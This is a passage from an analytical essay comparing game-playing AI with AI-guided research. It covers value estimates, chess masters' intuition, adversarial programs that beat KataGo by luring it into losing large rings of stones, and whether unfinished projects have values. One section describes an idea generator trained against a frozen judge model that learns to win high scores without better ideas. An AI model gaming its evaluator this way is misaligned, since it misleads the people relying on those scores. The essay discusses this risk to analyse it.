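Parallel attempts come closest to preserving the guarantee. If 20 copies of a research agent continue from each option and a reliable test scores their results, the average scores estimate what policy iteration requires, which is the value of each option when that agent does the remaining work. This is the research counterpart of the expert that compared only first moves, the weakest expert in the 2019 Hex study, and it takes a lot of agent time. Suppose one option leads to success 40% of the time and the other 30%. With 20 attempts each, the standard error of the difference is about 15 percentage points, which is larger than the difference itself. If each attempt takes a day, producing this inconclusive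 label takes 40 agent-days, whereas a 10,000-simulation search in Hex took Anthony and colleagues 0.3 seconds.

Noisy labels can still be useful if they are given less weight. Oren and colleagues multiply each action's estimated advantage over the current policy by *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²), where *σ*² is the variance of the estimation error and *τ*² is the assumed variance of the true advantages. When the two variances are equal, the estimate is halved. This improved overall performance in tests that included chess and 9×9 Go. But the method assumes that errors average out to zero. If small experiments consistently give overly favorable results for methods that fail at full size, giving those results less weight slows the drift toward those methods but does not reverse it.

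Because labels take a lot of computation to produce, it also matters which positions get them. In *Manipulating the Distributions of Experience used for Self-Play Learning in Expert Iteration*, Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2020) trained a separate policy to steer games towards positions where apprentice and expert disagreed. A laboratory could similarly save its slow evaluations for the kinds of decisions where they tend to overturn the first guess.

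### Whether extra thinking can be the expert

Longer analysis is by far the easiest of these experts to obtain, and Go seems to show that it is enough. AlphaGo Zero's search added over 2,000 Elo points without any new observations of the world.

Some research decisions work like this. If the developer plans to test a change over 50 games, a short calculation shows that the standard error of the win rate is about 7 percentage points, so the test cannot reliably detect a gain of 2 points. If the developer looked carefully at the training data, they would find almost no late positions from lost games. Both conclusions follow from facts already available, and an apprentice could learn to notice such problems immediately.

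Whether preventing resignation will actually restore the program's play is another matter. Looking ahead helps in Go partly because late positions are easier to judge, whereas in an imagined research project the uncertainty grows with every predicted result. Sun, Gordon and colleagues (2018), in *Dual Policy Iteration*, derived a bound for an expert that plans with a learned, imperfect model of the world:

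*J*(expert) ≤ *J*(apprentice) − Δ + O(*γδ*/(1 − *γ*) + *γα*/(1 − *γ*)²)

*J* is a cost, so lower is better, and Δ is the gain the expert would achieve with a perfect model. The model's average prediction error is *δ*, and *α* limits how far the expert may depart from the apprentice's choices. The number of future steps that matter is roughly 1/(1 − *γ*). When that number rises from 10 to 100, the factor multiplying the prediction error rises from 9 to 99, and the factor multiplying *α* rises from 90 to 9,900. These are worst-case terms, but they can easily exceed Δ.

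The bound is more encouraging for routine work, because the model only has to be accurate in situations that the current policy reaches. A language model that accurately predicts the results of small variations on familiar experiments could be a useful expert for choosing which ones to run. The bound is very weak for a new direction, which requires many steps and a large departure from the current policy.

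Even in games, the benefit of extra search varies. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the MuZero paper, reports that longer searches helped far more in Go than in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and suggests that planning matters most in games that require precision. Jang's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 also suggests that a lack of analysis is not always what limits research. The models ran experiments well but seldom stopped to reconsider an unpromising line of work, and Jang often had to ask the question that led them to a bug. The *TasteVal* results indicate that newer models are better at choosing experiments, so this weakness may not last.

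A laboratory can test whether a model's long analysis is better than its quick judgment. AlphaGo Zero adopted a new expert only after it had beaten the current one. Similarly, a laboratory can have a model pick the better of two finished experiments whose results it has not seen, first at a glance and then after long analysis. The analysis is worth imitating in the kinds of decisions where it is right more often than the quick choice. The test is slow, however. If the quick choice is right 60% of the time and the considered one 70%, testing each on 100 separate pairs leaves a standard error of about 7 points on a difference of 10. Using the same pairs for both would help, but a reliable answer could still take hundreds of finished experiments.

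## How chess masters' intuition compares with a value network

AlphaGo Zero played far better with search than without it, even after its network had become very good at judging positions. Psychologists have studied how people balance calculation and quick judgment since the 1940s, mostly in chess players. Their findings bear on the first step of the argument from games to research, which treats a strong player's feel for a position as a prediction of how the game will end.

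### How much masters calculate

Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and chess master, gave players an unfamiliar position and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. Grandmasters chose much better moves than weaker players, but they examined about as many continuations and looked about as far ahead. *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) repeated the experiment with 48 Swiss players and one of de Groot's positions. The players were in four groups whose average ratings were about 200 Elo points apart, from 2,317 for the masters to 1,699 for class B.

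| Players | Move quality (0–5) | First moves considered | Positions considered | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Groot: 5 grandmasters | 4.8 | 4.2 | 35 | 5.4 |
| De Groot: 5 experts | 2.6 | 3.4 | 31 | 4.8 |
| Gobet: 12 masters | 4.6 | 3.2 | 58 | 5.0 |
| Gobet: 12 experts | 3.3 | 4.8 | 58 | 4.6 |
| Gobet: 12 class A players | 2.3 | 6.5 | 57 | 3.7 |
| Gobet: 12 class B players | 2.5 | 4.8 | 34 | 2.9 |

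Stronger players in Gobet's sample searched deeper, but only by about 0.6 of a move for every 200 Elo points, counting White's and Black's moves separately. The masters considered as many positions as the class A players but looked at half as many first moves. The deepest line, 23 moves, came from a class A player. Gobet suspects this player could not judge the positions along the way and had to continue until the board was simple enough to understand.

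The masters examined about five positions per minute, while AlphaZero examined 60,000 per second when it played Stockfish. A player who examines so few positions depends heavily on picking the right ones and judging them well.

### Patterns in memory

De Groot also showed players a position for a few seconds, removed it and asked them to rebuild it. A grandmaster replaced 93% of the pieces correctly, while the weakest player, roughly class A, replaced barely half. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated this with a master, a class A player and a beginner. After five seconds with a middle-game position of about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the class A player eight and the beginner four. The master did not have a better memory in general, because the advantage disappeared when Chase and Simon shuffled the pieces at random. All three players then did worse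 than the beginner had done with real positions.

Chase and Simon also timed players as they placed each piece. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other tended to defend one another, stand side by side or share a color and type. Pieces placed after longer pauses were related to the previous piece little more than chance would predict. Chase and Simon concluded that players remember familiar groups of pieces, or chunks. The master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled-king positions or clusters of one color.

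The experiment had only three players and could not settle much by itself, but other researchers have replicated its main result in Go, bridge, music and programming. Its finding on random positions, however, needed correction. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined studies from several fields and found a moderate link between expertise and memory for random material. Chunks can explain this link, because even a shuffled position contains a few familiar groups by chance.

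In 1973, Simon and Gilmartin built a computer model of chess memory and extrapolated from its performance to estimate that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks (Gobet, 1998, *Expert Memory*). Simon and Chase compared this number to the vocabulary of a competent English speaker and thought that learning so many chunks would take at least ten years. In the theory, storing one chunk takes about eight seconds, so storing 50,000 would take only about 110 hours. Most of the ten years must therefore go into something else, presumably meeting the patterns often enough and learning which moves and plans go with them.

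Players still remembered a position after 30 seconds of distracting work, with a loss of only 6–8%, which chunks alone could not explain. According to Gobet and Simon's template theory (1996), frequent chunks grow into templates. A template has a fixed core, such as the pawn structure of a familiar opening, and slots for details that vary. A player can fill these slots in about a second. The template also gives the player likely moves, plans and an evaluation of the position.

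This resembles the division between AlphaGo's two networks. The associated moves narrow the search, as the policy network does, and the player uses the evaluation to decide when to stop, as AlphaGo uses its value network. Gobet suggests that players learn the moves sooner than the evaluations. This would explain an odd result by the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma, who found that in tactical positions, masters examined 52 positions on average, but an international master and a grandmaster examined only 23.

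### What calculation adds

The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that this account made too little of search. He explained chess skill by search, evaluation and general knowledge, and he thought 50,000 chunks was far too many, since a player might recognize the same pattern anywhere on the board. In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) accepted his criticisms that players store information faster than the original theory allowed and that chunks are larger, but they rejected the others. Experiments had shown that chunks include the pieces' exact locations, which supports the high estimate. They also pointed out that Chase and Simon had never excluded search. In Chase and Simon's theory, a player recognizes patterns in imagined positions as well as on the board, and each pattern suggests the next move to consider.

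Both sides therefore accept that masters calculate, and much of the disagreement about how far ahead they calculate depends on the positions used. In Gobet's study, a player with enough knowledge could see that White was winning without looking more than nine moves ahead. Campitelli and Gobet, in *Adaptive expert decision making* (2004), used more complex positions and found large differences in search depth between skill levels. Strong masters sometimes searched ten times as much as in earlier studies.

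Experiments with little thinking time suggest that masters rely on recognition, but the evidence is not clear-cut. *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) reviews a study in which masters chose moves about as well with five seconds per move as with two minutes, while class B players chose worse moves when given less time. It also cites an analysis of five-minute games in which stronger players still calculated more and sometimes spent over a minute and a half on one move, so even fast chess is not pure intuition.

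Chassy and colleagues studied a task closer to what a value network does. They showed 56 positions, for five seconds each, to 63 players, including eight rated above 2,700. The players judged who was ahead on a scale from −3 (Black is winning) to +3 (White is winning), and a chess program supplied the correct answers.

| Players | Average error |
|---|---|
| Answering "equal" every time | 1.71 |
| Candidate masters | 1.58 |
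| Masters | 1.52 |
| International players | 1.39 |
| World-class players | 1.17 |

Rating accounted for 44% of the variation in error, so quick evaluation clearly improves with skill. The first row shows the error expected from someone who never looked at the board, which follows from the test's equal number of positions at each level. Candidate masters did only 8% better than this baseline, and world-class players about a third better. The test was probably harsher than ordinary play, because decisive advantages are rarer in games between equals. Even so, a master's first glance seems to give a rough estimate that calculation then has to refine.

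Beginners may improve mostly by calculating better. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) fitted a search model to the moves of 30 people learning four-in-a-row, a larger relative of tic-tac-toe. The players gained 90 Elo points over five sessions. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of these points and overlooking less for 46, while the quality of the players' evaluations fell slightly. Evaluations did improve among 1,000 users of a mobile version, who began with worse ones. Neither group had anywhere near the years of practice behind a chess master's judgment.

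### Chess networks without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter network on the Stockfish engine's evaluations of positions from ten million chess games. Playing without search, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Its rating was lower against other programs, perhaps because they exploit weaknesses that people miss. Its training still depended on search, which Stockfish used to produce the evaluations.

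Later networks were trained through self-play. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes Leela's BT4 network as grandmaster-level without search. The network won all five games against a player rated above 2,100, but a typical grandmaster is rated about 400 points higher. The network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) recognizes a fortress (a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break) and finds the only move that draws.

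A network playing without a search program may still calculate internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues altered parts of Leela's internal activity while it solved puzzles. Changes at the squares where pieces would land later in the solution had an unusually large effect on its choice of first move. The puzzles were hard to solve without thinking ahead, so the network may look ahead less in ordinary positions. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though its look-ahead varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that learned preferences can override the look-ahead. A single pass through the network may therefore mix recognition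 with a little calculation, as a master's thinking does.

McGrath and colleagues (2022) also looked for human concepts in AlphaZero. They calculated measures such as king safety and material advantage for positions from about 100,000 human games, then tested whether a simple linear formula could recover these measures from AlphaZero's internal activity. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AlphaZero first learned the values of the pieces, then quickly learned a lot about openings, and later refined that knowledge. People learn chess in roughly this order.

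The similarity has limits. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) identified concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of a 270-million-parameter network. In deeper layers, accuracy fell to 50–65%. The network may still use the concepts there in a form that is harder to detect, but its final judgment is evidently not a list of human reasons.

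### Practice, teaching and reasons

The clearest difference is the amount of practice. Someone who plays ten games a day for ten years plays about 36,500 games. AlphaZero trained on 44 million chess games, about 1,200 times as many.

Teaching explains part of this gap. A coach can tell a student that an isolated pawn needs protection, and the student can use the advice in the next game. AlphaZero learned without such advice. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) showed that people can also learn from the network. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero and illustrated each with puzzles and their solutions. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved more such puzzles after studying the examples. The study was small, and some of the improvement could have come from practice with the puzzles, but the grandmasters studied only a tiny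 number of puzzles compared with the number of games AlphaZero played.

Players can also give reasons for their judgments, which a value network cannot do. De Groot nevertheless thought much of a master's knowledge could not be put into words, and Gobet and Simon cite experiments that support this. Occupying players' inner speech did not harm their memory for positions or their choice of moves, but occupying their visual imagination did. Words seem to matter more for communicating and checking a judgment than for forming it. A laboratory deciding whether to spend months on a proposal would still want reasons, which a value network could not give.

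Neither kind of intuition transfers freely to new positions. In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, players performed about 200 Elo points worse in openings they did not play, enough to make a grandmaster play like a master. This would be expected if chunks are tied to particular squares. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a network in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Over 100 games against opponents with an average rating of 2,041, the network won 23% and drew 14%. It could still play, but it had scored better in standard chess, though against weaker opponents. Go networks far above human level can also misjudge unfamiliar positions badly.

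### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman studied errors in human judgment, and Gary Klein studied firefighters who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn these regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because people can feel equally sure when neither condition holds.

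Chess meets both conditions. In research, the answer depends on the judgment. The table puts illustrative numbers on Nanda's point about slow feedback:

| Judgment | Time until the result | Results in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a chess position is winning | Under an hour | 36,500 |
| Whether a small experiment will work | One day | 2,500 |
| Whether a project will succeed | Six months | 20 |
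| Whether a research direction will pay off | Three years | 3 |

Small experiments on similar systems resemble each other, so a researcher can learn which signs matter. A research direction, however, depends on new equipment, funding and other people's discoveries, and the conditions that favored the last direction may no longer apply. Kahneman and Klein observed that professionals often have real skill in some parts of their work and none in others, without noticing where their skill ends. A researcher whose hunches about experiments are usually right might easily put too much trust in a hunch about a whole field.

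Machines could overcome the shortage of practice more easily than the lack of regularity. If 1,000 copies of a research agent each ran one small experiment a day and trained a shared network on the results, they would pass the researcher's ten-year total in three days. More copies would help much less with judging research directions, because they would all share the single history of science that Tao described.

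Feedback can also mislead when a prediction helps bring about the outcome. Kahneman and Klein recall a physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch without washing his hands, and infected them. A laboratory that gives its best people and most of its computing time to the projects its director favors may confirm the director's intuition in a similar way. An AI agent that allocates computing time by its own predictions would have the same problem. Making a Go program play out some of the games it would have resigned addresses a similar error, and a laboratory could likewise fund a few projects that its director or its model had rated poorly.

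## Where superhuman Go networks misjudge positions

Go meets Kahneman and Klein's two conditions as well as chess does, and Go programs get far more practice than people. Yet the best programs make mistakes that a beginner could avoid. The clearest evidence involves KataGo, David Wu's open-source program, which builds on AlphaZero's method and is the strongest available to the public. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that beats KataGo almost every time but loses to human amateurs (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

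### Training an opponent to find mistakes

This program, the adversary, learned much as AlphaZero did, but from games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to choose the reply, so it favored moves that work against KataGo, even if a better opponent would punish them. The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game against the full program, so it first played an early, weak version of KataGo. It then played later versions, and finally the latest one with more and more search.

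The first adversary exploited how games end and are scored. A game ends when both players pass, and under the rules used, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones. The adversary left stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo, playing without search, passed without capturing them. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's value output put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of the games. The adversary's own value output was almost exactly right, so a network can learn to judge these positions.

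Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing early, which made this adversary lose every game, and trained a second one. Training it took about 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo's network. Using 600 simulations per move, the new adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to play well above the best human level. When KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games, but it ranked among the beginners on a public Go server.

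### A ring of stones

The second adversary wins by capturing one large group. In Go, players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

```
. O O O O O O .
O X X X X X X O
O X O O O O X O
O X O O O . X O
O X X X X X X O
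. O O O O O O .
```

In this simplified example, a ring of 16 black stones (X) encloses seven white ones (O), and more white stones enclose the ring. The outer white stones have more liberties beyond the diagram. The empty point inside the ring is the last liberty of both the ring and the seven white stones, so whoever plays there first captures the other's group.

Wang and colleagues describe a full game in which KataGo, playing Black with 1,600 simulations per move, loses such a ring:

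1. White opens with odd, inferior moves. Before move 10, KataGo already puts its chance of winning above 90%.
2. At move 20, White begins a small square of four stones that looks doomed by normal standards. White's other stones stay near the edges, and Black takes over the center.
3. From move 74, White uses the doomed stones to start an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves, Black's stones in that area link up into a closed loop while White slowly surrounds them.
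4. Just before move 189, Black can still save the loop with one simple move and win by a huge margin. Even someone who had played for only a few months might find it, but KataGo plays elsewhere.
5. Move 189 cuts off the last escape. The game continues for another 109 moves, but Black cannot make up the loss.

In games like this one, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

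People can use the method too. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) describes Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, as an amateur player. Pelrine learned the method from the adversary's game records and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on the server, which ran a version of KataGo. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

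Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it had never trained against either and its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo. Human players have since used the same method to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

### Why networks misjudge the ring

Wu suspects the cause is how the network counts liberties. KataGo is mainly a convolutional network, in which most layers pass information only between neighboring points, so a count for a large group has to travel from stone to stone. Around a closed loop, the count can return to its starting point and include the same liberties again. A ring with four liberties might then look as safe as one with eight. Wang and colleagues found evidence for this by changing the color of one stone in a real game position so that the loop no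 longer closed. This changed the score by at most one point, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this explanation by training a Go program with a transformer, a type of network in which every layer can relate distant points directly. The program reached professional level, but a newly trained adversary beat it in 78% of games, again by capturing a loop. Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause, though it may make the problem worse. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu et al., 2024) compared a purely convolutional network with one that also had transformer layers. Measured on 24 of the adversary's games, the probability of a successful attack was 70% for the convolutional network and 24% for the mixed one.

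Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, it makes the same mistake when playing the attacker, so the games never produce the result that would correct the error. However, Ju's networks learned from a million human games, without self-play, and the convolutional one was still vulnerable. Large, endangered rings hardly ever occur in either kind of training. Self-play may explain why they stay rare even after a program has played millions of games.

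### Defenses and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with loops. The original adversary then lost all 400 games against a May 2023 version that used search. But after further training against the new networks, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 simulations.

Tseng and colleagues went on to attack later versions of KataGo and tested two defenses of their own. One was the transformer. The other was an arms race of nine rounds, in which KataGo trained against the current adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. They trained new adversaries against the result of each defense:

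| Defense | KataGo-style program's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loop positions in training, until May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| Loop positions in training, until May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks require more compute, but all of these adversaries still won by capturing loops. The loops differed in size and in the stones inside them, but these differences matter little to a person, since an amateur can defend by capturing the inner stones first. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in a December 2023 version of KataGo, which needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations, though more search made it much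 less effective.

In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the earlier problem positions correctly. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because loops combine with so many other features that some configuration will always be missing from the training data. People, by contrast, usually understand the idea after a few examples. KataGo has since adopted a transformer network. AI Sensei, a service that analyzes Go games, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but only an adversary trained against the new network could show whether loops still defeat it. Tseng's result gives little reason to assume that changing the architecture is enough.

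### Why more search helps only so far

Search corrects a bad evaluation when it reaches later positions that the network evaluates correctly. With loops of stones, those positions may come only just before the capture. The network evaluates every earlier position as safe, so the search may spend few simulations on defensive moves.

Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost and went back to its last chance to win each one. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions with 1,600 simulations, but found a winning move in eight with 500,000. However, an adversary that trains against more search learns to set traps that take more moves to play out. In games against KataGo at ten million simulations, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. If each turn offers five plausible moves, two extra moves multiply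 the number of continuations by 25. KataGo failed to find a correct move in five positions from games it had lost with a million simulations per move, even when given a billion simulations.

Search can also make errors matter more, because it favors candidates with high estimated values, including those that are overestimated. Suppose a judge scores candidates, such as moves or research ideas. The candidates' true values average 50, and the judge's errors average zero. The true values and the errors each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The second and third columns of the table show what happens when the judge picks the candidate with the highest score.

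| Candidates | Score of the chosen one | Its true value | Chance of choosing a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 72 | 61 | 1% |
| 100 | 85 | 68 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 49% |

The judge is unbiased on average, but the candidate it scores highest is usually both good and overrated. Choosing from more candidates still improves the result, but it also increases the overestimate, from zero to 23 points.

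The last column adds a blind spot by making one candidate in 1,000 a trap, with a true value of 10 and a score of 99. This hardly affects the judge's average accuracy, and someone who rates ten candidates at a time would rarely notice. But with 1,000 candidates, the judge picks a trap about half the time, and the average true value of its choice falls to about 43, which is worse than choosing at random. In a game, searching the opponent's replies exposes some overestimates, but only if the network rates those replies as strong.

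### What this means for unusual research ideas

A model that judges research could have the same weakness. Suppose it is right about 90% of ordinary proposals but only 10% of unusual ones, and one proposal in 100 is unusual. Its overall accuracy is 89.2%, so a test on a typical sample of proposals would barely reveal the problem. The unusual proposals may include those that matter most, such as the early work on deep learning. The model's confidence would not reveal the problem either, since KataGo's was above 99% in positions it was about to lose. Agreement among several models would also be weak evidence if they had all learned from the same literature, since several independently developed Go programs share the weakness to loops.

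Because Go is zero-sum, when KataGo mistakenly gave Black a 99% chance of winning, it also gave White's winning plan a 1% chance. A research model could dismiss a strange but sound proposal in the same way. That error would be harder to discover than an overestimate, which a laboratory notices when the experiment fails, because nobody would run the underrated experiment. Favoring strange ideas in general would not solve the problem, because most of them are bad.

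It is fair to object that the result of an experiment, unlike an adversary's moves, does not depend on what a model gets wrong. The adversary needed the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on one graphics processor to learn how to beat KataGo. KataGo's history supports the objection, because enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before. If a research model only rates proposals from people who ignore its scores, its rare mistakes will probably stay rare.

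The objection fails once a laboratory trains an idea generator to get high scores from the judge model. The generator then has the adversary's role, because the judge is frozen while training reinforces whichever proposals it scores highly. The generator's task is even easier than the adversary's, since a proposal needs only a high score and the adversary had to win real games. If the judge was trained on how researchers received published papers, as Scientific Judge was, the generator might learn to imitate the wording of successful papers without having better ideas. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the proposals may score highly throughout.

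The problem becomes more serious the harder the laboratory optimizes. In the example above, picking the best of ten ordinary proposals carries little risk, but long training against a fixed judge resembles a search through far more than 1,000 candidates. The laboratory could run some of the generator's top-rated experiments, compare the results with the predictions and retrain the judge. In Go, such retraining worked well against known attacks, but in the nine-round arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defenses. A research laboratory would also have to wait for experimental results in every round.

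## Whether an unfinished research project has a value as a position does

A laboratory can retrain a model on its errors only if there is a correct value to compare the model's scores with. Every Go position has a correct value, even when KataGo gets it badly wrong, but it is less clear that a half-finished research project has one.

### Why every Go position has a value

In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo asked whether a chess position has an objective value, defined without vague ideas such as a "perfect player". The theorem now named after him applies to games like chess and Go, in which two opponents take turns and nothing is random or hidden. In every position of such a game, either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can secure at least a draw.

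Modern textbooks prove this by working backwards. Every final position has a score, say 1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black wins. The value of an earlier position *s* is then

*v*\*(*s*) = the largest *v*\*(*s*′) if White is to move, or the smallest if Black is

where *s*′ stands for each position that one move can produce. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, show that Zermelo argued differently, and credit the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár with a clear statement of the theorem in 1928–29. The theorem guarantees that a value exists but gives no practical way to find it.

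AlphaGo's value network had an easier target, the expected result *v*(*s*) under a fixed policy. This value also exists for every position, because the rules and the policy determine how likely each complete game is. Anyone with the program can estimate it by playing many games from the position and averaging the results. With 1,000 games, the estimated winning chance has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

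Perfect play is not much use as a standard for research. A perfect mathematician would write down a correct proof immediately, so every provable conjecture would have the same value regardless of the progress so far. It is more useful to estimate how a project will turn out when real people or programs continue it. Estimating this as precisely as in Go would require a complete state, a final outcome, a fixed scoring rule, a known set of possible later moves and a known player.

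### What a research project lacks

Zermelo's definition of a chess position included whose turn it was and whether either side had castled. Kalmár proved that a player who can force a win can do so by looking only at the current position.

The state of a research project would include its code, data and notes, what the team knows but never wrote down, what rival groups are about to publish, and whether the hypothesis is true. A model would have only the records. Suppose half the projects with similar records have a 90% chance of success and the other half have a 10% chance. The best estimate from the records is 50% for all of them, which is off by 40 percentage points for each project. The state also includes whatever else the team has changed, because those changes can affect whether an idea works. In *Eric Jang*, Patel mentions rumors that training runs at some AI laboratories failed because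 ideas that were good separately interacted badly.

The outcome of a research project is also less definite than that of a game. A game of chess could in theory go on forever, but Zermelo counted an endless game as a draw. Research has no such convention. One team can shelve a project and another can revive it 30 years later, so there is no date after which a project has definitely failed.

Even a finished research result can change in value, whereas a win at Go stays a win. Jang suspects, for example, that some of the tricks that let KataGo train with little compute matter less on newer chips. A project's value is an average over its possible continuations, and nobody can list them all. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points or passes, but a researcher may end up using an instrument that nobody has invented yet.

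### One project, two teams, two deadlines

Suppose a new method for training Go programs works on a 9×9 board but not yet on the full board. A small team could continue immediately, with a 5% chance of success each month. A large laboratory would need five months to move the project onto its own systems and then have a 15% chance each month. After *n* months of work with a monthly chance *p*, the probability of success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

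| Who continues | Success within 6 months | Success within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Small team | 26% | 71% |
| Large laboratory | 15% | 95% |

The project's files are identical in all four cases. With a six-month deadline, the project is worth more if the small team runs it, and with two years it is worth more if the laboratory does. How promising the project is therefore depends on the team and the deadline.

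A value network trained on the small team's past projects, with success judged after six months, might correctly learn to predict a 26% chance of success, which would be far too low for the laboratory's two-year plan. Go programs largely avoid this mismatch because they keep generating games with a recent policy. A research archive records what people achieved with the tools of their time, but the next team may consist of AI agents that work much faster. *TasteVal* controlled for differences in execution by having the same coding agent carry out every model's experiments.

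*Seer* (2026) illustrates the problem. Its value model was trained on recorded runs of agents researching answers to questions, with labels that were zero throughout a failed run and rose towards the end of a successful one. A value model trained this way can rank unfinished runs, but its scores are not the probability that a particular new model would succeed if it continued from the same point.

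A value becomes well defined once researchers fix everything that the question leaves open. Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Investigate Next*, did this for a research agent called MIRA. One part of MIRA reads a selection of the project's records and decides what to investigate next. A fresh agent then carries out the investigation and adds its findings to the records. A running score between 0 and 1 measures the best result so far, and the value is its expected further rise:

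*V*(*o*) = E[final best score − current best score | *o*, *π*]

Here *o* is the selection of records and *π* is the policy that makes the remaining decisions within a fixed budget. If the best score so far is 0.60 and projects with similar records usually finish near 0.75, the value is about 0.15. The value depends on the policy, so it would be different for a better team, which might get much further.

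Samanta and colleagues trained a model to forecast this quantity on four kinds of small research task, such as finding a formula that fits a data set. When only five example runs of one kind were available, training first on the other three kinds reduced the typical forecast error by 0.053 compared with training on those five runs alone. Partial progress apparently looks similar enough across these tasks for a model to transfer some of what it learns.

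### Negative results and late payoffs

Samanta and colleagues define the value by the final result because an experiment can fail and still help. In their system, a failed experiment doesn't raise the best score, but if it rules out a wrong hypothesis, the forecast of the final result might rise from 0.15 to 0.20.

Suppose a laboratory is planning a six-month project that depends on an untested assumption. The project has an 80% chance of success if the assumption holds and none if it doesn't. The assumption has a 70% chance of holding, which gives the project a 56% chance overall. The laboratory also has a fallback project with a 50% chance of success. If it first spends a week testing the assumption, and switches to the fallback if the assumption fails, its chance of success rises to 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%.

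If the test comes out negative, the laboratory is left with the fallback at 50%, so its prospects look worse than before, but the test has saved it from spending six months on a doomed project. The decision to run the test deserves credit whatever the result, and a model that learns only from whether each experiment "worked" would not learn this.

*JANUS* (2026) describes a research agent that predicts the results of its proposals and gives each proposal three scores, one for the expected improvement, one for how much the result would clarify which direction to pursue, and one for the new options it would open. A true value function would need only one number, since clearer directions and new options matter through their effect on the final result.

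The benefit to other laboratories is harder to include in a project's value. If ten of them are about to start projects that rely on the same false assumption, and each has a similar fallback, publishing the negative result raises each one's chance of success from zero to 50%. The outcome of the laboratory that ran the test doesn't reflect this benefit. Go doesn't have this problem because a game affects only its two players.

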